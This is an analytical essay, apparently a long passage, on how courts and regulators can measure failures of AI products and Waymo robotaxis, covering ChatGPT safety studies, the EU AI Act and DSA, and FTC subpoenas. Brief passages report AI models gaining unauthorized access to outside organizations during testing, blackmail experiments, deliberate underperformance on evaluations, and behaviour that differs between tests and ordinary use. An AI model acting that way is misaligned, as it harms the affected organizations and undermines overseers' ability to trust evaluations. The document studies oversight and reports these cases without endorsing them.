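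The 1,200 replies came from only 60 prompts. If the within-prompt correlation is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 114 independent replies, and the 95% interval is roughly 44% to 62%. That interval applies only to prompts like those CCDH wrote. The programming interface also lacks some of the safeguards in the ChatGPT app, so a teenager using the app might have received fewer harmful replies.

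*Fake Friend* can prove that simple pretexts worked and that harmful replies to the prompts it tested were routine. This is good evidence of foreseeable misuse and a design weakness. It can't show how many teenagers receive such replies, or that anyone acted on them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published that October, estimates from real traffic that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. This figure measures users' distress rather than the model's behavior, so it includes suicidal people who received excellent answers and leaves out healthy people who received dangerous ones. It shows that the danger was foreseeable and that even a small failure rate would affect many people. If the model gave a dangerous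 reply to one in 1,000 of those users, about 1,200 people would receive one every week.

OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's guidelines in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI estimated that the update had cut unsatisfactory replies on these subjects in real traffic by 65%, but it did not give the earlier rate. A plaintiff could use the test to show that a safer design was feasible, since OpenAI built one. OpenAI chose the conversations, wrote the guidelines and ran the automated judge, but a company has little reason to exaggerate the failures of its own earlier product.

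The two studies can't be combined to show that ChatGPT harms 53% of 1.2 million people a week, because CCDH's prompts were not a sample of what those people write. To find the real figure, clinicians would have to judge the replies in a random sample of the conversations that OpenAI identified. Both studies came out after Adam's death, so they can't prove what OpenAI knew while he was alive, but in cases about later injuries they can be used to show what it knew.

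### Europe's new presumptions

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers death, physical injury and medically recognized harm to mental health. It applies only to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, so no court has used it yet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and the needs of the group it is meant for.

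The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

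The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, notably because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

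Under these rules, a family like the Raines could start with the transcripts and ask for OpenAI's moderation records, safety tests and internal discussions of the instructions. If OpenAI withheld them, it would have to prove that ChatGPT was safe. The presumption of causation would probably help less, because suicide has many causes and a court may not accept that it "typically" follows from a flattering chatbot. The broad presumption could also become circular, since "likely" is close to what a claimant has to prove in an ordinary civil case. Its value will depend largely on how much less than that the courts demand.

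The starting date may also cause disputes. ChatGPT has been on the market since 2022, but the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. A new model would probably count as a substantial modification, while a small change to the system prompt might not.

### Judging a tendency before anyone is hurt

Several principles of product liability are useful to an evaluator. Courts compare a design with a feasible alternative, hold the developer responsible for foreseeable misuse, and distinguish evidence of a danger from evidence that the company knew of it. The European rule on disclosure would also suit regulators, because a developer that withholds its logs should not benefit from the resulting lack of a violation rate.

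But liability law begins with an injury, and injuries are a biased and late sample of a model's behavior. If one user in ten million came to serious harm, a product with 800 million users would produce 80 potential lawsuits, while a product with 8,000 users and a rate 100 times as high would probably produce none. The number of suits reflects a product's popularity as well as its danger. A settlement, as in *Garcia*, can compensate a family without any finding. A verdict for the Raines would establish that one version of ChatGPT was defective and contributed to one death, but not how often that version gave dangerous replies or whether its successors do.

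*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. Their case doesn't depend on a particular death, though they can use individual tragedies as illustrations. They have to prove that the claims were false or misleading. Whether it is misleading to call a product safe will depend partly on how often it fails, so the states need evidence of failure rates, which the families mostly don't need.

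An evaluator who wants to act before anyone is hurt must predict that people will use the model in a certain way, that it will then respond dangerously at some rate, and that such responses are likely to cause harm. Each prediction needs its own evidence. Car safety regulators have long had to make such predictions, since a recall doesn't require an injury. They had an unusually clear case when Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses.

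## Waymo and stopped school buses: a defect shown by field failures

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around it. After a news report, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees car recalls, opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car passed near the children and then drove past the bus's extended stop arm. The agency knew of only this one incident, but it thought similar ones had probably happened already because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

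### The violations and the recall

The school district in Austin, Texas, had been recording such incidents with cameras on its buses. On November 20, it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The district's letter listed 19 illegal passes since the school year began. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of them came after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that it had updated its software. Waymo refused to suspend service.

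The district's count rose to 20 in early December and to 23 (Education Week, 2026) by January 23, 2026, when a second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), opened an investigation. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Some reports from November 2026 still give the year-old count of 19 for Austin.

Waymo filed a recall on December 10, 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on. Waymo had already sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, so the recall required no further work on them. The company linked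 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and said no collisions had resulted.

Waymo released the software correction in stages, so a car that passed a bus on November 10 may not have received it yet. The five violations in the district's letter are therefore weak evidence that the correction failed. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that Austin officials knew of at least three violations after November 17, when every car had the correction.

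NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one later violation. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

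On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether a repair was adequate. The agency says that most of the incidents it has identified happened after the repair (Claims Journal (2026), in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*), but it has not found that the repair failed. Waymo says that it has greatly improved its cars' behavior around school buses and has received no citations since March. At the end of November, it recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars for two other faults, entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), so those recalls don't show that the cars still pass school buses.

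### How many failures make a defect

American recall law does not specify a failure rate that makes a product defective. The leading case concerned wheels that General Motors had fitted to pickup trucks in the early 1960s, some of which failed suddenly on the road. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, Leventhal (1975) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that a part counts as defective when it suffers "a significant number of failures" in normal use. The government doesn't have to identify the engineering cause. By "significant", Leventhal meant more than a trivial number, but this normally would not be a substantial percentage of the parts produced.

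The government had statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures. A statistician projected that contacting every owner known to have reported a failure would have raised the total to 1,503. GM had installed about 810,000 of these wheels, so the two figures are only about 0.05% and 0.2% of them. GM did not deny that a significant number had failed.

Whether a number of failures is significant depends partly on the component's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable components, and the component's importance to safety. A few dozen failures may be enough for a steering system but not for a radio. The government must also show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk. The same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, applied what it called a "commonsense" approach to that question when GM argued that a carburetor defect might not be dangerous enough.

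Leventhal excluded failures due to normal age and wear, so the failure of old brake pads doesn't prove a defect. For parts that owners normally replace, the government has to show failures before the usual replacement age. Once the government shows a significant number of failures that aren't excluded, the burden shifts to the manufacturer, which can win by proving that owners abused the product in ways it could not have foreseen. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with heavy campers, and the court sent the case back for a trial on that question.

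The events counted must also be failures of the product. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia restated the test in *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1987), a case about cars that skidded when braking, and the government lost. Any car can skid on a wet road, so a list of skids is weaker evidence of a defect than a list of broken wheels.

NHTSA's 2016 guidance, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2016), set out a second way to establish a defect in software. Under it, software counts as defective once the cause of a hazard is known, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Waymo's recall report gave both a cause and a record of failures for the old software. NHTSA has evidence of failures in the repaired software but has not announced a cause.

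Waymo can't use the usual excuses of wear and misuse by owners. Software doesn't wear out, and Waymo recorded its first failure within about a week of widely deploying the August release in mid-September. Waymo also owns all the affected cars.

### Why about twenty violations can be strong evidence

Twenty recorded passes of stopped school buses are much stronger evidence of how a system usually behaves than twenty troubling replies from a chatbot, which may show little. A car that drives past an extended stop arm has broken Texas law, so no automated judge or panel of raters is needed to classify what it did. Most of the evidence is also on video. The district's buses stopped on ordinary streets on ordinary school days, and the cameras recorded which cars went past. The district did not set up the situations or search through thousands of attempts for the worst ones, as a tester looking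 for copied articles might.

The shared software also matters, because 20 Waymo cars that pass a bus while running the same release are more like one driver who has passed 20 buses than 20 drivers whose separate mistakes must each be corrected. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. The violations also resembled one another. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that some cars in the district's videos slowed or stopped before driving on, which is what the fault Waymo described would produce.

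The potential harm is severe as well. In one Austin incident, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

### How many buses, and how many human drivers

The district's count doesn't give the violation rate, because we don't know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered. Twenty violations would be a rate of 1% in 2,000 encounters but 0.01% in 200,000. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each car, but Waymo has not published it. NHTSA also keeps its total count of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

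The fault's frequency is better measured per encounter with a stopped school bus than per mile. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault came over about seven weeks, when its cars drove roughly 14 million miles, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. But few of those miles involved a stopped school bus, and Waymo could improve the figure just by running more taxis at night, when few school buses operate.

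The district's stop-arm cameras can't supply the missing number, because they capture only cars that fail to stop. Waymo could count encounters from its cars' records, but that count might leave out the worst failures. If a car doesn't recognize a bus, or if a remote assistant says that the bus's signals are off, the software may not record an encounter with a stopped school bus. Investigators could check for missing encounters by comparing the cars' locations with when and where the buses stopped.

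A comparison with human drivers needs the same kind of data. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed the rates at which people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give those rates. The company believes that its November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Five other vehicles also passed the bus on January 12, but the NTSB studied that stop because a Waymo car had passed the bus, so we can't use it to estimate how often other drivers do.

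The district could estimate the difference from its videos and a traffic count. Suppose its cameras recorded 4,000 illegal passes in a year, 20 of them (0.5%) by Waymo cars. Waymo cars would have passed buses illegally about half as often as other cars if they made up 1% of the traffic on those routes at those times, and about five times as often if they made up 0.1%.

Even if Waymo's vehicles pass stopped school buses less often than human drivers do, that wouldn't prove they have no defect. Traffic law doesn't permit a driver to pass a stopped school bus because others do it more often. Under Leventhal's test, the failure rates of comparable components are relevant, but it isn't clear that a human driver is a comparable component. The human rate is more useful for deciding whether the risk is unreasonable. Waymo says that in November 2025 it corrected a fault across its fleet in two weeks.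 If it can do that, being somewhat safer than people is a weak reason to leave a fault in place.

### Waymo's overall record

Waymo's main reply is that its cars are much safer than human drivers overall, with 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries and 92% fewer that injure pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. These figures cover all kinds of driving, and encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part of that. A car could pass every stopped bus it met and still have an excellent overall record, just as a truck with a low crash rate could have defective wheels.

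The overall record is more relevant to choosing a remedy. If Waymo's cars prevent many injuries, taking them all off the road could do more harm than good, because some passengers would travel in more dangerous cars instead. But the district asked only for a suspension during certain hours, and a recall doesn't necessarily interrupt service.

A more direct reply is that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus, and that none of the passes caused a collision. That is reassuring, but the number of passes is small. Zero collisions in the 29 passes that Austin and Atlanta had counted by January would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 10% per pass.

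### How to judge a repair

That 10% comes from a simple rule that is also useful for judging a repair. If a car fails in a share r of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no failures in n encounters is

(1 − r)^n.

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For small rates, it is approximately

r = 3/n.

After 300 encounters without a failure, the upper bound is therefore 1%, so the test rules out only failure rates above that. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Repeated encounters with one bus at one stop resemble each other and so provide less information, which means more of them would be needed.

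A short test can't meet that standard. The Austin district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour session with two cars, and a district official reported two or three more violations afterward. Even if each car had approached a bus once a minute without a mistake, the 480 encounters would have ruled out only failure rates above about 0.6%. They would also have shown little about how the cars behave on busy streets, where other cars are moving and a remote assistant may give the wrong answer.

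Even one failure after a repair shows that the repair did not eliminate the behavior, and it raises the upper bound on the new version's failure rate. With one failure in 300 encounters, the 95% upper bound is about 1.6%, compared with 1% with none. Failures of the old version can't establish the new version's rate, but they are a good reason to require more testing before accepting that a repair worked.

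NHTSA stated that most incidents came after the repair, but the repair could still have helped a great deal. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished the repair, and the new inquiry began almost a year later. Suppose there were 20 violations in those two months and 25 in the next nine months of school. Most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to fewer than 3. If the cars were also meeting more buses each month, the rate per encounter would have fallen even further.

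Waymo's claim that it has received no citations since March may also be true. School was in session for about five months between then and early November. If Waymo had still been receiving an average of one citation a month, the chance of receiving none in that time would be less than 1%. But police issue a citation only if they learn of the violation and choose to act on it, and the first failure that Waymo identified did not lead to one. NHTSA may have counted other incidents without citations. It is also possible that most of the later violations happened before the end of March and that a subsequent update largely solved the problem.

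To find out, NHTSA would need the number of violations and encounters for each software release. In December 2025, it asked Waymo for the software version at the time of each incident, which would let it match each failure to a release.

The choice of the next repair also depends on what caused each later failure. The correction Waymo described in its recall may have worked as intended without preventing the January 12 violation, in which a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. The inquiry still covers that violation, because NHTSA's definition of the system under investigation includes any related systems outside the car that contribute to its driving. If many of the later violations happened this way, Waymo would need to train its assistants better or prevent cars from moving in response to an assistant's answer while a stop arm is out.

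## How the European Union tests a model and hears its developer

American regulators had to ask Waymo how often its cars met stopped school buses. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to test some AI models itself under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission mostly examines what a large online company did about a risk. Before a final decision under either law, the company can see much of the evidence and respond in writing.

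### From questions to a test

The AI Act has special rules for companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. All of these companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Suppliers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control.

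None of these duties sets a maximum rate of bad outputs, so a test that brings out dangerous behavior doesn't prove a breach by itself. It is evidence of a breach if it shows that the company overlooked a risk that a competent assessment would have found, or that its safeguards don't work.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, prefers to begin with informal technical talks with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". If these are not enough, the Office can formally request information, and then test the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*. Before testing, it must consult a board of national representatives. It can test only if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the company complies, or if it is investigating a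 large-scale risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. A request for access to the model must state its purpose, reasons and deadline.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The Commission can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

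So far, the Office has publicly used only the power to ask questions. The first formal requests are dated August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission sent them to more than 30 companies and asked mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). That summer, OpenAI's models had hacked into a platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic's had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In November, the Commission was still questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 or any fine.

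Staffing may be one reason. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began. That is roughly one for each company that received questions. A study by the group Pour Demain, described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030.

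### Testing without the developer's logs

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how the Commission evaluates a model. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, access to the servers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a conversation. It can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have. With this access, a tester could calculate the probability that the model reproduces a given passage, run the model with and without its filters, or suppress the internal activity that distinguishes a test from ordinary use.

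The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of its tests. This keeps the developer from learning the prompts and training the model to pass them. But the developer then has no record of what the testers asked, how often they tried or which settings they used. The Commission's own log would be the only protection against cherry-picking, and the implementing rules don't expressly require the Commission to keep one.

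The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. Before appointing one, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before. This is sensible because an expert who hopes for more such work may be reluctant to report that a test found nothing. The developer can object to an expert, but its objection is a ground for ending the appointment only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't qualify.

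### What developers promise to test

Developers are supposed to find the main risks before the Commission does. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code from July 2025. Its safety chapter commits them to testing what a model can do and what it tends to do. The results must be valid inside and outside the test setting, and others must be able to reproduce them. The chapter suggests methods such as adequate sample sizes and repeated runs.

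The Code also requires strong elicitation. Testers should give the model tools like those it would have in real use, try as hard as a realistic attacker would, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. This is the right way to test for dangerous abilities, but when the test is for a tendency, as in the blackmail experiments, the report also needs to state how often the behavior occurs under ordinary conditions.

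Signatories must normally have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models too. They can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an adequate assessment, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories could rely on the second exception often as long as there is no settled view of who is qualified. The AI Office has published a workshop report on that question, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission was still seeking experts' advice on evaluations that outsiders carry out in close contact with the developer.

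*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes clear that signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the act. But a signatory's test reports give the AI Office results to check. If the Office reruns a developer's test and gets a very different result, it has good reason to look further.

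### Answering the Commission

Before the Commission fines the supplier of a general-purpose model, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. Each page can hold up to 4,700 characters, so the reply can run to more than 35,000 words. Attachments that contain only evidence don't count toward the page limit if they are proportionate.

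The deadline may be a bigger problem than the page limit. A developer could generate 20,000 new replies in a day, but if one person had to judge them at one a minute, the work would take about eight weeks. The developer can ask for more time, but the Commission doesn't have to grant it.

The company can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named to the Commission may see the rest of the file unredacted. They can't share what they read with the company. The Commission can also withhold its internal documents.

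The European Commission's rules don't mention the test prompts, the scoring instructions or a right to rerun the test. If the transcripts count as part of the file, the company's outside experts should be able to check them, but if the Commission treats them as internal documents, perhaps nobody on the company's side can. The Commission is free to disclose whatever it needs to prove its case, so it could remove this uncertainty by promising to release the transcripts with any finding that relies on them.

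### Meta's scam advertisements

The DSA's duty to assess and reduce risks covers very large search engines as well as platforms. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission sent Meta preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had opened its investigation in April 2024. It relied on public evidence, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints passed on by regulators in Ireland, the Czech Republic and Austria.

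The Commission alleges that Meta assessed the risk poorly and did too little about it. According to the findings, Meta did not sufficiently examine familiar tactics, such as AI-generated advertisements that seem to show public figures recommending an investment. It also failed to adopt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting them. The risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments.

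An investigator can establish most of this by reading Meta's reports and examining its tools. The Commission says that millions of deceptive advertisements were displayed billions of times, but it doesn't estimate what share of all advertisements were scams. It also didn't have to prove how often any AI model breaks a rule. But if Meta defended itself with a rate, such as a claim that it already blocks 99% of scam advertisements, the Commission would need to check that figure before calling the safeguards inadequate.

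Meta can now examine the file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can formally decide that Meta broke the law and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In a similar case from November, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission objects to how TikTok assessed and reduced the risk that its feed would show vulnerable users more and more videos about sadness or body image.

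### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot subject to these stricter DSA rules. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that the Commission classified it as a search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties.

The Commission will then be able to review how OpenAI assesses and reduces ChatGPT's risks to minors, users' mental health, elections, fundamental rights and public security. For example, it could ask whether OpenAI had studied how well ChatGPT's safeguards work in long conversations with suicidal teenagers, and what OpenAI did with the results. The Commission would not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The DSA also lets approved researchers request data from very large services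 to study such risks. If they obtained a random sample of conversations, with adequate privacy protection, they could estimate failure rates that only OpenAI can measure now.

The AI Act also applies to ChatGPT, but the Commission can't freely combine the two investigations. Under the July amendments, the DSA assessments and audits are the starting point for AI systems that are part of very large services. Officials can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission may therefore have to request the same logs twice.

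### The ban on "nudification"

A ban that took effect on December 2, 2026, comes closer to a rule about outputs. It applies to "an AI system that generates or manipulates" child sexual abuse material. It also applies to systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or of such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed ...". Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

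The proof an authority needs depends on whom it accuses. A supplier doesn't violate the ban just because its system once produced such an image. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union limited the ban on supplying a system to two situations. In the first, making the material is the system's "intended purpose". In the second, making it is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and correct misuse.

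| Accused | What the authority must prove | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a tool made to undress people | Purpose | Advertising, instructions, the interface |
| Supplier of a general image tool | Foreseeable, reproducible output and inadequate safeguards | Repeated tests, complaints, comparison with other tools |
| Organization or professional using a tool | Purpose of making the material | Prompts, account records, messages |

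The law doesn't specify how often an output must recur to be "reproducible". If a plainly worded request produces the output in 60 of 100 runs, it is clearly reproducible. If the request produces it once in 5,000 runs, a patient tester could get it again, but few users would. The law is also unclear about how effective safeguards must be. The ban requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but the law's introductory text accepts measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A system with a low but nonzero violation rate may therefore be lawful.

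To prove that safeguards are inadequate, an authority could send the same 1,000 requests, including common workarounds, to the accused system and to a similar one with good safeguards. If 120 succeeded on the first and 4 on the second, the supplier would struggle to argue that nothing better was available. Testers could use photographs of consenting adults. The resulting images would not be illegal, but a system that never checked for consent would probably treat a photograph of someone who had refused no differently. Tests for child abuse material are much harder to arrange because making it is normally a crime, and the exemption for legitimate testing depends on national law.

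The public counts of Grok's images would not prove a violation of this ban. The ban does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, which rules out many of the swimsuit pictures that researchers counted as sexualized.

The AI Office enforces the ban for systems that run on their supplier's own model or belong to a very large platform. National authorities enforce it for the rest, which usually includes small "nudify" apps built on somebody else's model. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement. In those countries, there may be nobody to bring the cases that are easiest to prove.

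### Which protections catch mistakes

Some procedural rights mainly serve fairness to the accused, but notice of the exact charge also makes the finding more likely to be correct. EU product safety rules, which the AI Act applies to these cases, require an authority to give the exact grounds for its decision. A developer can't check a charge that its image generator "makes illegal images" unless the charge includes details, for example that version 4.1, with its standard filters, did so for 120 of 1,000 listed requests on November 10.

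Disclosing the prompts and scoring to the developer probably does the most to catch mistakes. A developer who has them can usually rerun the test without anyone's permission, so disclosure matters more than a formal right to a rerun. The prompts would have to be replaced afterward, which is reasonable when the finding could cost a company 3% of its turnover.

The EU's procedure is weaker at separating the tester from the decision-maker. The Commission chooses the test, appoints any experts, writes the preliminary findings and decides whether those findings were right. Officials who have spent a year on a case may find it hard to accept that their test was flawed. In competition cases, a hearing officer independent of the investigators protects the parties' procedural rights, but the implementing rules for AI models don't create a similar post. The Commission could still have a second team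 score a random sample of the replies before it decides.

Companies can also go to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Judges usually leave complex technical assessments to the Commission, but in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that courts must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent. That review comes long after the test, and judges can't have the test rerun if the model no longer exists. The July amendments let the AI Office order the companies behind the systems it supervises to retain data and documents. The office should use that power to preserve the tested version as soon as it opens a case.

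### Acting before the evidence is complete

These protections take time. If an image generator were producing 500 illegal pictures of children a day, waiting 21 days for a written reply would allow about 10,500 more. Suspending the feature for those three weeks would inconvenience lawful users, but a mistaken suspension would be easy to reverse. That difference in harm can justify suspending the feature on evidence too weak to support a fine.

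EU law lets the Commission order interim measures against a general-purpose model, including keeping it off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of a violation. A prima facie finding means that the evidence appears to show a violation before anyone has responded to it. For AI systems, product safety rules let an authority act before hearing the company in urgent cases, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterward.

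A temporary order could become permanent in practice, because developers replace models every few months and a suspension of half a year could last for most of a model's commercial life. The rules on interim measures against models set no time limit, and the developer has no right to see the file at that stage, although EU law gives it a general right to be heard. The Commission could reduce this risk by releasing the prompts to the developer's outside experts at once, having someone else repeat the test within days, and ending the measure if the repeat test doesn't confirm the result.

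### The American subpoenas

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has started by seeking documents and testimony. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives as well, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

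Subpoenas can uncover evidence that no outside test would produce, such as failure rates a company measured but did not publish, or warnings that executives ignored. If a company had advertised that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, and its own tests showed that the model complied 10% of the time, the FTC might prove deception without testing the model itself. But documents can't supply a rate that the company never measured, and they are only as reliable as the tests they describe. An evaluation under Article 92 could measure the rate directly but would not show what executives knew.

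The company also gets to respond at different points in the two systems. If Anthropic or OpenAI refused to settle, the FTC would have to bring a case before an administrative judge or a federal court to get a binding order. The company could then cross-examine the FTC's experts, which it can't do in a written reply to the European Commission.
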